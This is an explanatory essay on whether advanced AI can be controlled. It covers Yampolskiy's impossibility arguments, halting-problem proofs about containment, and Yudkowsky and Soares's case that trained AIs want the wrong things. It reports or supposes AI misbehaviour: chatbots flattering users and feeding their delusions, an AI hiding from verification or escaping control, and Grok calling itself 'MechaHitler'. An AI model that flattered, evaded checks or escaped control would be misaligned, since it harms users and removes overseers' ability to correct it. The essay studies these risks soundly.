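The paradox proves that no machine can be under explicit control, if that means carrying out every order that anyone can put into words. Neither can a soldier or a sheepdog, because nothing anyone did would count as complying with "Disobey!" Yampolskiy distinguishes this from an order that is merely impossible to fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", but the difference matters little to the owner, who can't get what she asked for in either case. A real assistant might ask her what she meant, or do nothing, and she could still direct, correct and stop it afterwards. The paradox gives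 no reason to expect that a car will fail to stop when told to. Engineers could also avoid the paradox by restricting the orders a machine accepts. Elevator passengers, for example, can choose only a floor, and nobody thinks the elevator is out of control for that reason.

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is more substantial. He criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal of Yudkowsky's under which an AI would carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become better people. Yampolskiy calls present humanity H0 and the improved version H10000000. The wishes of H10000000 might appal H0. For example, the improved people might decide that having children is wrong and let the species die out. An AI that served them would therefore have to impose their values on the people now alive, or replace those people with others who preferred them.

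This objection is serious for an AI that goes straight to the end of the extrapolation, but weaker for one that lets living people refuse each step. In *Is AI alignment impossible*, a forum discussion of the paper, one reader replied that Yampolskiy's versions of control could all be impossible while people still managed to build an AI that made the future much better. The reader gave Yampolskiy's requirement about H0 as an example.

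Yampolskiy also argues that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from people's, because otherwise its advice would be useless. But an adviser can be useful just by knowing more. A patient consults a doctor because the doctor knows more medicine, and hopes that they both value the patient's health.

The remaining kinds, implicit and aligned control, are the ones most engineers would want. Yampolskiy covers them in a few lines, saying that they fall between the two extremes and that each trades some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. When von Wendt and Ellen summarized the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected to this step. The commenter said the paper discussed two extreme points in a space with many dimensions, dismissed the rest, and gave no support for the claim that no point in that space could work. The commenter agreed that controlling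 a superintelligence was a severe problem, but thought the arguments relied on odd meanings of words. The objection seems right about the middle cases, since a car that pulls over at the first safe place gives its passenger a good deal of both obedience and safety, even though it guarantees neither perfectly.

### Dangerous people and clever machines

A dilemma underlies the four cases. If people control the AI, some of them will give it contradictory or murderous orders. If the AI can refuse such orders, people no longer make the final decision. Yampolskiy thinks malicious users are an especially hard problem because any safeguard that stops them also limits everyone else's freedom to use the AI.

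Here, too, much depends on how complete the control has to be. A bank vault with a time lock stays shut at night, even for the manager, but the bank still controls the vault because it chose the lock and can replace it. An AI could similarly refuse to help with a massacre while the right people kept the power to change its rules or shut it down. Someone would have to decide who the right people were, and they might abuse the power, as generals and presidents sometimes do. That is a grave political problem, but societies have long lived with versions of it, and it does not make control a contradiction in terms. The harder question is whether a superintelligence would let anyone change its rules. Bostrom's argument about goal preservation addresses that question, and the dilemma adds nothing to his argument.

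People may also need less control than Yampolskiy has in mind. He grants that losing control to an AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". He also thinks a system that gave up some capability for some control could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk. A reader who mainly wants humanity to survive could accept his whole case against complete control and still want to build that system.

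He also argues more directly that the less intelligent cannot permanently control the more intelligent, because whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as smart as it is. People would therefore need a controlled super-superintelligence before they could build a controlled superintelligence, and something smarter still before that. He supports this with a theorem from control theory by Conant and Ashby, which he reads as showing that any effective regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. People could hardly hold a model of a superintelligence in their heads.

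The researchers Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, agree that control might be nearly impossible if the AI were much smarter than people and trying to escape. But they point out that people have the advantage of designing the system, so they can choose its goals. An AI that only wanted to help people would not need a guard smarter than itself. Yampolskiy's own comparison of people to babies partly supports them, because babies do get far more intelligent beings to look after them.

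Control theory also gives examples of imperfect control that works well. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house warm by acting only on errors in temperature. Yampolskiy quotes a result that this kind of regulator can never be 100% efficient, because if it removed every error it would have no information left to act on.

Some of the results Yampolskiy collects from other fields pose a more serious problem for controlling AI. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can work out what a person wants from behavior alone. When a man loses at chess, he may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and his moves fit both explanations. This is a problem for Russell's plan to have machines learn preferences by watching people, and assuming that simpler explanations are likelier does not solve it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a better method would need further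 assumptions about people, which the machine cannot get from observation. Yampolskiy also draws on theorems about what computers can decide, and *Impossibility Results in AI (2021)* surveys many more results.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy asks, "Why do so many researchers assume that the AI control problem is solvable?" He found no proof that it is, and he puts the burden of proof on those who say it is. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem is not in a class of unsolvable problems before they spend resources on it. According to his publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, nobody should develop AI without such a proof.

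Requiring proof that a superintelligence can be controlled before anyone may build it has some merit. A drug company must show that a drug is acceptably safe before selling it, and a superintelligence could do more harm than any drug. But regulators ask drug companies for trials, not mathematical proof, and they do not conclude that a drug is harmful because trials are missing. Likewise, the lack of a proof that AI is controllable does not show that it is uncontrollable. Yampolskiy found that earlier writers who thought control impossible had no rigorous proof either. Computer scientists also do not always wait for proofs. For example, cryptographers built the encryption behind online banking on the unproven assumption that certain problems are hard to solve.

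Ideally, Yampolskiy would like the proof he demands to be constructive, meaning that it produces a working method of control. But in the same paper he says that even if someone could construct a safe system, proving that it was safe "would still be impossible". If so, nobody could provide the proof he prefers even if a safe design existed, and its absence would not be evidence that control is impossible.

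### Is partial safety worthless?

Yampolskiy's other premise is that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's survival is at stake. Taken literally, this is hard to believe. If a carelessly built superintelligence had a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people alive and a carefully built one had a 5% chance, building it carefully would cut the expected number of deaths from 4 billion to 400 million. Yampolskiy must think such a reduction has some value, because he ends the paper by urging more people to work on making AI safer, even if they never make it completely safe.

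The premise makes more sense as a standard for deciding whether to allow advanced AI to be built. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, let alone put everyone else on it. Even a very small yearly risk might be unacceptable, because it would add up for as long as the machine ran. This is a good reason to hold back, but it concerns how much risk people should accept and does not help to show that the risk cannot be made small.

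Yampolskiy expects failure because of what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security, which holds that every security system eventually fails. If a system has not failed yet, he says, "just wait longer". No record of success, however long, could count against this claim. He also predicts that every future safety mechanism will have an irreparable flaw. Even if this is true of locks and passwords, one could still ask how serious the flaws in future safety mechanisms would be and whether people would find them in time.

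### What a proof of impossibility would need

Yudkowsky warned long ago that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. That warning applies to Yampolskiy's conclusion. A kind human being is not quite the counterexample Yudkowsky needs, because kind people are neither superintelligent nor under anyone's control. But Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's description of what a real impossibility proof would have to show. Roughly, it would have to show that, when an AI rewrites itself, either nobody could know that its goals would stay stable through many rewrites with a low total probability of failure, or nobody could know, with the same low probability of failure, that those goals were tied to the results its programmers intended.

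Yampolskiy's general arguments about prediction, explanation and checking show, at best, that the probability of failure cannot be zero. None of them establishes a minimum above zero, so they don't rule out a "low probability of failure".

Paul Christiano made a different reply. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within 10 years or provably impossible, so an early failure to solve one is little evidence of how hard it is. The summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* and Bergal (2019), which summarizes the same views, both give the figure as 100 years, which makes the rule much less reassuring. Christiano added that if the clean versions of the control problem were impossible, the real one would probably be messier, and messy problems tend to break up into a long list of fairly easy tasks. He also said that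 a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would help people agree not to build advanced AI.

This is a rule of thumb about past problems, and alignment may not resemble them. But it weakens one of Yampolskiy's arguments, that the lack of a working control mechanism today is a sign that there will never be one.

Yampolskiy often makes a weaker claim, that unsafe AI is likely. When a reporter asked how AI would turn catastrophic, he replied by email that catastrophe was not guaranteed "but very likely", because most non-human agents would not share human values by default (Courthouse News, *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*). His paper likewise compares the first human-level AI to a random draw from the designs that are easiest to build, few of which would be safe. This claim may be true, but it depends on how engineers choose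 and train their systems, and it could be true even if a safe design exists.

### How specialists have responded

No academic journal seems to have reviewed the book. The publisher's page quotes praise from the physicist Max Tegmark, from Barrat and from the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who says that AI is "likely to become uncontrollable", a weaker claim than Yampolskiy's. Aaronson commented on a draft of the 2022 paper, which includes a list of reasons for pessimism that Rob Bensinger of MIRI supplied. Yampolskiy ends the paper by challenging AI safety researchers to address uncontrollability directly, but for the most part they have not responded.

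Most of the replies are forum comments. One commenter on *The control problem*, a later post in the same vein, took its main point to be that machines' physical needs would in the long run matter more than any friendly goals people gave them. The commenter could imagine robots turning the Earth into one big foundry, but asked why this was logically necessary, since the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with.

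The researcher Linda Linsefors thought that von Wendt and Ellen's summary picked out some of the weakest parts of Yampolskiy's paper and undersold the most important part, its survey of impossibility arguments from other fields. She expected the summary to make people less interested in his work.

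## Do theorems of computer science show that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

Besides his general arguments, Yampolskiy relies on theorems about what computers can and cannot work out. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to apply such theorems to AI, and it concludes that total containment is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society's press release broadened this to control in general with the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The paper's theorem is correct, but it proves much less than either title suggests.

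### Two theorems about programs

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. It can be hard to tell which a program will do. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, a claim in number theory from 1742, is false. Running it can never show that it runs forever, because it might stop at the next number.

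In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Suppose a program H could solve it. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program P and uses H to check whether P would halt when given its own code. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When D is given its own code, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that it will halt, and halts if H outputs that it won't. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

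*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that records whether each book will ever have a sequel. An author who looks up her own book and then does the opposite will always prove the catalogue wrong.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour, such as ever printing the letter X, and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Rice's theorem applies to harmlessness, because whether a program is harmless depends on what it does. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is written, so a simple checker can still tell whether a program is under 100 lines long.

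### The containment proof

Alfonseca and colleagues start from the best case, in which people have already stated exactly what counts as harm. They imagine a program, Harm, that takes another program and a description of the world, and answers whether running that program will harm anyone. A second program blocks whatever Harm rejects and runs everything else. They then show that Harm cannot exist:

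1. Take any program M and any input, and ask whether M halts on it.
2. Write a new program that first runs M on that input, in isolation so that M itself can't hurt anyone, and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. If M halts, the new program reaches the harmful instruction. If M runs forever, it never does.
4. Harm would therefore reject the new program exactly when M halts. It would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

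No checker, therefore, is right about every possible program. This limit doesn't depend on intelligence and applies equally to the software on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and nothing terrible has happened. To apply the result to superintelligence, they also assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, so checking the machine would mean checking every program it might run.

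The proof also does not rule out a cautious checker. By their definition, containing a machine means stopping it when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. A checker that rejected every program with the harmful instruction would reject all the programs in the proof. It would wrongly reject those in which M runs forever, but nobody would get hurt. A better checker could approve the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. The theorem implies that it would always reject some harmless programs, which would make it less useful without making it less safe.

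Alfonseca and colleagues partly accept this. They say that in practice the best people can hope for is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Engineers would consider such a rate more than good enough.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied the month after the paper came out. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. Anyone can predict the behavior of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Researchers in formal verification prove that programs are correct, and they have done so for an operating system.

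Alfonseca and colleagues had already accepted that verification works for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they think that a machine meant to tackle epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. CSER answers that an AI does not need to run arbitrary programs to be very capable, and that engineers could build one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose the ones that serve their purposes.

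CSER is right about the logic, but the practical situation is less reassuring because today's AI agents routinely write and run new programs, and companies value them for it. Engineers could make an agent run each program in isolation and under a time limit, but somebody would have to insist on this even when a less restricted agent got more done. CSER also concedes that a program whose consequences are predictable in principle may still be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

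The original paper gives an example of how large that gap can be. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, compared with other programs that have the same number of internal states. No method finds it for every number of states. When Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper in 2021, nobody had settled the case of five states, where the best known program halted after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state program runs longer before halting. So mathematicians can solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, but the next case is much harder. The six-state record holder in the 2021 paper takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

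### From tic-tac-toe to a neural network

The tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy calls fully controllable is easy to verify. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards. A laptop can quickly check the program's move on every one.

A neural network also does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts. Melo and colleagues point out that one could in principle check every input. But a language model that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to check in practice.

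Algebra proves facts about all numbers without trying each one, and a similar method might prove facts about all of a network's inputs. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) found a limit to this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They studied an idealized transformer that reads a text and either accepts or rejects it. An algorithm can decide whether the transformer accepts at least one text, but in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the network. If "accepts" stands for "misbehaves", a safety inspector would face the same problem in checking whether any text makes the network misbehave.

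The difficulty arises because a small transformer can contain an enormous counter. The length of the shortest text it accepts can grow like 2 to the power 2ᴺ, while the transformer grows only modestly with N. For N = 10, that length is a number with 309 digits. No test would include such a text, but no user could type it either, and real models limit the length of their inputs. So this worst case matters less than it first seems to.

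The problem remains hard even with shorter inputs. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reports a proof by Agarwal that deciding whether even a simple feed-forward network is aligned on all its inputs is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Großmann stresses that such results concern the worst case, and that particular networks or properties may be much easier to check. But a superintelligence that wanted to hide something could try to make itself one of the hard cases.

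### Building AI that people can check

Because Rice's theorem means that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, Melo and colleagues want engineers to build AI from a small set of parts and operations that they have already proved safe, so that anything made from them is safe too. They also want the AI always to halt, so that a second program, the judge, can inspect its output before anyone uses it. If the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a harmless standard reply.

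This guarantee covers one output at a time, but an agent calls its model repeatedly and may never finish. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, proposes a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. There should be few enough final states, perhaps 32, that human specialists can examine each one. The paper concedes that halting makes alignment possible to check in principle, but does not make a system aligned or the check practical. The same method would also work for building an AI that is provably misaligned.

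*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that filters separate from a language model cannot always pick out harmful prompts or answers. Großmann explains that the proof constructs models for which no efficient filter can tell a harmful prompt from a harmless one. It relies on standard assumptions in cryptography, roughly that some codes are too hard to break in the time available. The proof does not show that ordinary filters are useless, but it does count against assuming that a filter that uses little computation can guarantee the safety of a much more capable model.

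In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Gumbau Mezquita objects to the halting proposal. He grants that people can check a single finite system by exhaustive search, although this may take impossibly long, as it would for chess. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in every possible finite system. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this matters because an AI that rewrites itself may become any such system.

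He then applies Rice's theorem to an AI that rewrites its own program. Suppose the AI follows a fixed rule for each rewrite, and the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

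That conclusion goes beyond the theorem. Even if no algorithm can answer a question for every program, the answer for a particular program may be easy to find, as CSER pointed out about the earlier paper. An AI could also accept only changes that came with a proof of safety. It would miss some safe improvements, which Gumbau Mezquita regards as a sacrifice of generality, but a cautious owner might gladly accept that. The owner would not need to be as clever as the AI, because a small program can check a formal proof even when finding the proof took great ingenuity. Gumbau Mezquita also says that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

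### Who writes down what counts as harm?

A proof that a program is safe rules out only the kind of harm the proof defines. In the 2021 proof, harm is a single instruction that a program either reaches or doesn't. But real harm usually comes from ordinary instructions, such as sending a message or buying a chemical, whose effects depend on the rest of the world.

Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a medicine binds to a protein. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Then a new pathogen appears that uses a closely related binding mechanism, and the same work could help someone make a weapon. Nobody could have written a rule in advance that classified this project correctly, because the relevant fact was unknown or did not yet exist.

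Guaranteed Safe AI, the most ambitious proposal for verified AI, deals with this using three parts. A world model predicts the results of actions, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI will stay within the specification or quantifies the chance that it won't. Großmann replies that the guarantee holds only if the world model and the specification are right, and that an accurate model of an open, changing world is a lot to assume. Melo and colleagues likewise say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty of their scheme.

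This objection seems more serious than the halting problem, but it applies most strongly to a broad rule like "does no harm". People can write narrower rules, such as that a program never connects to the internet or that a pump never exceeds a certain dose, and engineers can often prove that a system obeys them. Such proofs would strengthen capability control, but they would not show that a superintelligence's advice was good for the people who took it.

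### What other impossibility results add

*Impossibility Results in AI*, by Brcic and Yampolskiy, lists more than forty results and sorts them by the kind of obstacle involved. Rice's theorem is a limit on deduction. Other results are limits on induction, since a finite amount of data always fits many different rules. Some concern cases where two different causes produce identical data, and others concern problems that are solvable but take too long. There are also trade-offs, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system has every property people want.

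The survey also grades the proofs. Yampolskiy's own claims get mixed marks, although he is one of the graders.

| Yampolskiy's claim about advanced AI | Is it proved, according to the survey? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | Yes | Follows from Rice's theorem |
| Unpredictable | Yes, but not rigorously | Depends on what "superhuman" means |
| Unexplainable | No | Treats an explanation as a mathematical proof |
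| Incomprehensible | No | Treats an explanation as a mathematical proof |
| Uncontrollable | Yes, but not rigorously | Holds only under "degenerate conditions" |

The last row refers to the paradoxical order to disobey. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that this argument would rule out even a person's control over himself, which they take as a sign that the definition of control needs more work. They also note that Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators, on which Yampolskiy relies, covers only the best possible regulator, so an adequate one need not meet its condition.

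In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) prove that perfect alignment is impossible for AI systems general enough to carry out any computation. Their proof also rests on the halting problem, and on Kurt Gödel's related theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs still applies. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that people keep many different AIs that can hold one another in check.

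Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, does not use the halting problem, and asks how long alignment would take even if everything else went well. In his model a person and an AI are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and want to cooperate, but start with different beliefs. They exchange messages until their estimates of how good the outcome of a task will be differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. If the task has D possible states, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

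D + 1/(ε²δ²).

D can be very large. A task that depends on 50 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰ states, about a quadrillion. At one message per state and a thousand messages a second, the two would have to talk for about 36,000 years. Nayebi also proves that no method can avoid such delays when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large, and that noisy messages and limited computing power make the delays far worse.

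The number of messages needed depends heavily on the assumption about beliefs. Nayebi cites an earlier result by Aaronson that if the two start with the same beliefs, they need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. They would need on the order of a thousand messages to agree within 0.1 with 90% probability. A person and an AI will never start with identical beliefs, but a model that has learned from human writing presumably starts closer to people than two arbitrary agents would be to each other. People also rarely need to agree about every state of a task before they can safely start on it.

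Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody will ever obtain a 100% guarantee of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". *The control problem* argues that even probabilistic guarantees cannot be obtained for the long-term risk of extinction, but gives no formal proof.

The acceptable failure rate depends partly on how often people use the system. Großmann warns that very rare failures add up. If a model gave one harmful answer in a million and answered a billion questions a day, it would give a thousand harmful answers daily.

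## Why do Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI to want the wrong things?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on theorems about every possible program. Their argument concerns the AIs that companies make today and the way companies make them. It has four steps:

1. Engineers grow a modern AI rather than design it, so nobody puts its goals in by hand.
2. An AI that has learned to succeed at hard tasks behaves as though it wants things.
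3. Training settles how the AI behaves in familiar situations. Many different goals would produce that behavior, and they could lead to very different behavior once the AI had new powers.
4. Very few goals call for keeping people alive. A superintelligence with any of the others would kill everyone as a side effect.

They mean their title as a warning and do not claim complete certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but the warning is still good advice.

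### Grown, not crafted

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains that the weights start out random, so at first the model produces nonsense. A training program then gives the model the beginning of a text and checks how much probability it gave the actual next word. For each weight, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower number would have made that word more probable, and nudges the weight in that direction. It adjusts all the weights at once and repeats the process, called gradient descent, billions of times. The resulting model can write and reason, but an engineer who looks inside finds only billions of numbers. Kraus recounts that the book compares engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will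 turn into behavior.

Soares contrasted AI with ordinary software in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Before 2000, programmers stored years as two digits, so they had in effect programmed computers to crash at the turn of the century. They fixed the problem by changing the code. Soares said people expect to correct an AI in the same way, but engineers program the process that tunes the numbers, whereas "the AI is the tuned numbers".

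Critics of the book mostly accept this description but dispute what follows from it. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier points out that Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would write an AI's code by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. If that is the real danger, how engineers built the earlier versions hardly matters, and Collier wonders why the book emphasizes it so much.

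This history suggests that Yudkowsky was confident in his conclusion before he had the new argument, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The two arguments also have different consequences. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who understood intelligence well enough to craft an AI carefully should eventually be able to build one that does what they mean. It is therefore important to their case against present methods that companies grow their AIs. But they still have the older worry, and suggest elsewhere in the supplement that whatever people learn from today's models may stop applying once AIs start modifying themselves.

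### Does a capable AI have to want anything?

Many readers object to the word "want". *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, grants that a crafty, sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to describe a pattern of behavior and make no claim about feelings. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they define an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Soares gives an example in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. If a blender full of oranges emptied itself, went to the pantry, filled up with apples and found a socket, people might start to talk as if it had goals, though nobody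 thinks an ordinary blender does.

The book's example is the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces, sets traps and exploits its opponent's mistakes. Any program that wins at chess will protect its queen, because programs that lose their queens tend to lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same holds for other hard tasks. Someone who develops a drug or repairs a large program will meet obstacles that nobody listed in advance. A company that rewards an AI for finishing such tasks also rewards it for finding ways around obstacles. In the book's words, a mind learning to succeed "is being trained to want".

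The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for a premise they depend on, that nobody can soon build an AI that is superintelligent at honestly answering questions but has no other long-term goals. People could ask such a system how to cure cancer or produce cheap clean energy, and act on the answers themselves. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this premise, and comes from people who expect companies to build "a much better version of ChatGPT" rather than a hostile machine they would have to outwit. The engineer Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, likewise suspects that people's intuitions about AI mislead them, because every intelligence they have known evolved biologically.

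One of Yudkowsky and Soares's replies is that prediction and steering are hard to separate. They argue in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?* that an AI would have to steer its attention to the parts that matter in order to predict a complicated world, and that the best way to find something out is often to run an experiment. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* answers that this shows only that a system without agency will miss some predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it would not control the weather as a result. That seems right, and an AI could also propose experiments for people to run.

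They give a better, practical reply in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, where they say that passivity conflicts with usefulness. When models have been a bit lazy, companies have retrained them to push harder, and more difficult problems call for more initiative. *Aren't AIs just tools?* documents that companies are also building agents on purpose, because customers want them and investors are excited about them. The evaluator METR has found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own is growing exponentially. Piper does not dispute the trend. She had an AI modify a computer game, which it did flawlessly on the first try, and she says that companies are not limiting their ambitions to a better ChatGPT.

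This settles what companies are building, but not whether they have to build it or whose goals an agent pursues. Suppose someone asks a language model for the next step toward growing apples, carries it out, tells the model what went wrong, and asks again. Together they will get around many obstacles, which is all Soares's definition requires. But the goal comes from the person's request, and she can change it by asking for something else.

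The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds on this possibility in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He agrees that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals to the limit would be dangerous if those goals were even slightly wrong. But he thinks engineers should aim for an AI that follows instructions in safe ways, and that such an AI could have many odd motives without doing much harm. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that only extends its user's will is possible in theory, but they expect it to be very hard to make. They add that an AI might look docile only because it has few attractive options, just as many people who seem lazy become energetic and grab resources when they play a board game.

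### Squirrels, ice cream and a red barn

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but people did not come to want descendants above all else. They came to like sweet and fatty food, sex and friendship, which tended to lead to descendants at the time. Conditions have since changed, and people now eat ice cream that does them no good and use birth control.

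Natural selection worked through such indirect motives because it had to start with simple brains. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, the supplement's fullest account of the comparison, gives the example of squirrels. A squirrel that understood winter, hunger and mating could hoard nuts as part of a plan to have offspring. But its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain capable of such a plan, so selection favored those with a simple urge to hide nuts. The urge works well enough, even though a few studies have found that squirrels recover 30% or less of what they hide.

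Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also strengthens whatever most easily improves behavior at the time. They think this has already happened with flattery. Training often rewarded chatbots for flattering the user, and the chatbots seem to have acquired something like a basic impulse to do it. The impulse does the most harm when the user is close to psychosis and the chatbot goes along with the user's delusions.

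On another page of the supplement, they make the point more generally with the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks from the owner, any of which would lead it to paint the barn. But if it wanted approving looks and became powerful enough to get them some other way, it might stop painting.

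The same page describes an online poll that asked whether you would pay one dollar to have a million children around the world each born with one of your chromosomes, with their parents' agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares equate this with having 21,739 children. They divided a million by 46, but a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the figure should be about 43,000. Either way, accepting would be an enormous success by the standard of natural selection, but nearly half of the more than 1,500 respondents refused. At $10,000, only 30% accepted. The respondents were Yudkowsky's followers, who are not typical people, and the page advises against taking the poll too seriously.

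### Is gradient descent like evolution?

The harshest critics of the comparison between natural selection and AI training are Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that natural selection could shape people's motives only coarsely, because it acts on genes, which contain none of what a person learns during life. They liken it to tuning a program that trains a neural network, whereas gradient descent tunes the network itself. Quintin Pope made a similar point earlier in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*.

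Barnett and colleagues think a child's learning is a closer parallel to AI training, since both change the connections that produce behavior. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too, and they say that in such cases you do get what you train for.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference, and *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* gives figures for how large it is. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much.

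Yudkowsky and Soares think the differences between gradient descent and human evolution make matters worse. Early humans did better if others saw them as honest and friendly. A small genome cannot hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the simplest way for evolution to produce people who seemed like good friends was to produce people who really were, at least some of the time. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate patterns for what to say in each situation, so it has less need for the simple solution of making the AI care.

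This is a serious reply, because fine control over behavior is not the same as fine control over motives. It also weakens the example of the child, since she may have inherited a tendency to absorb the morals of those around her. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that picking up preferences this way is peculiar to humans, perhaps because of peer pressure and tribal life.

But the more the two processes differ, the less we can learn about AI from the human case. That case shows that optimizing for one thing can produce creatures that want another, but not that an AI's preferences will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", as the book puts it. And if a model consists largely of separate patterns, it looks less like a mind with a single alien purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" is that language models as of 2024 were mostly collections of fairly shallow patterns. They expect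 later systems to become deeper, but then how the patterns combine into goals matters a great deal, and we can learn little about that from evolution.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a forum post, compares training to breeding animals instead. People turned wolves into sheepdogs by choosing which animals to breed, and they could reject the ones that bit. Christiano has suggested that if the smartest friendly people carefully bred humans for friendliness, this would plausibly work until the humans they bred were far more capable than people today.

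Kraus similarly objects that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, check how it is going, devise tests and change what they find. They also work for companies that have to sell useful products and obey the law.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that engineers can train only for good behavior on the surface. In typical situations, an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness will both act helpfully. They add that noticing a problem is easier than fixing it. For example, after xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". They also doubt that fixes tested on a weak AI would hold for one strong enough to kill everyone.

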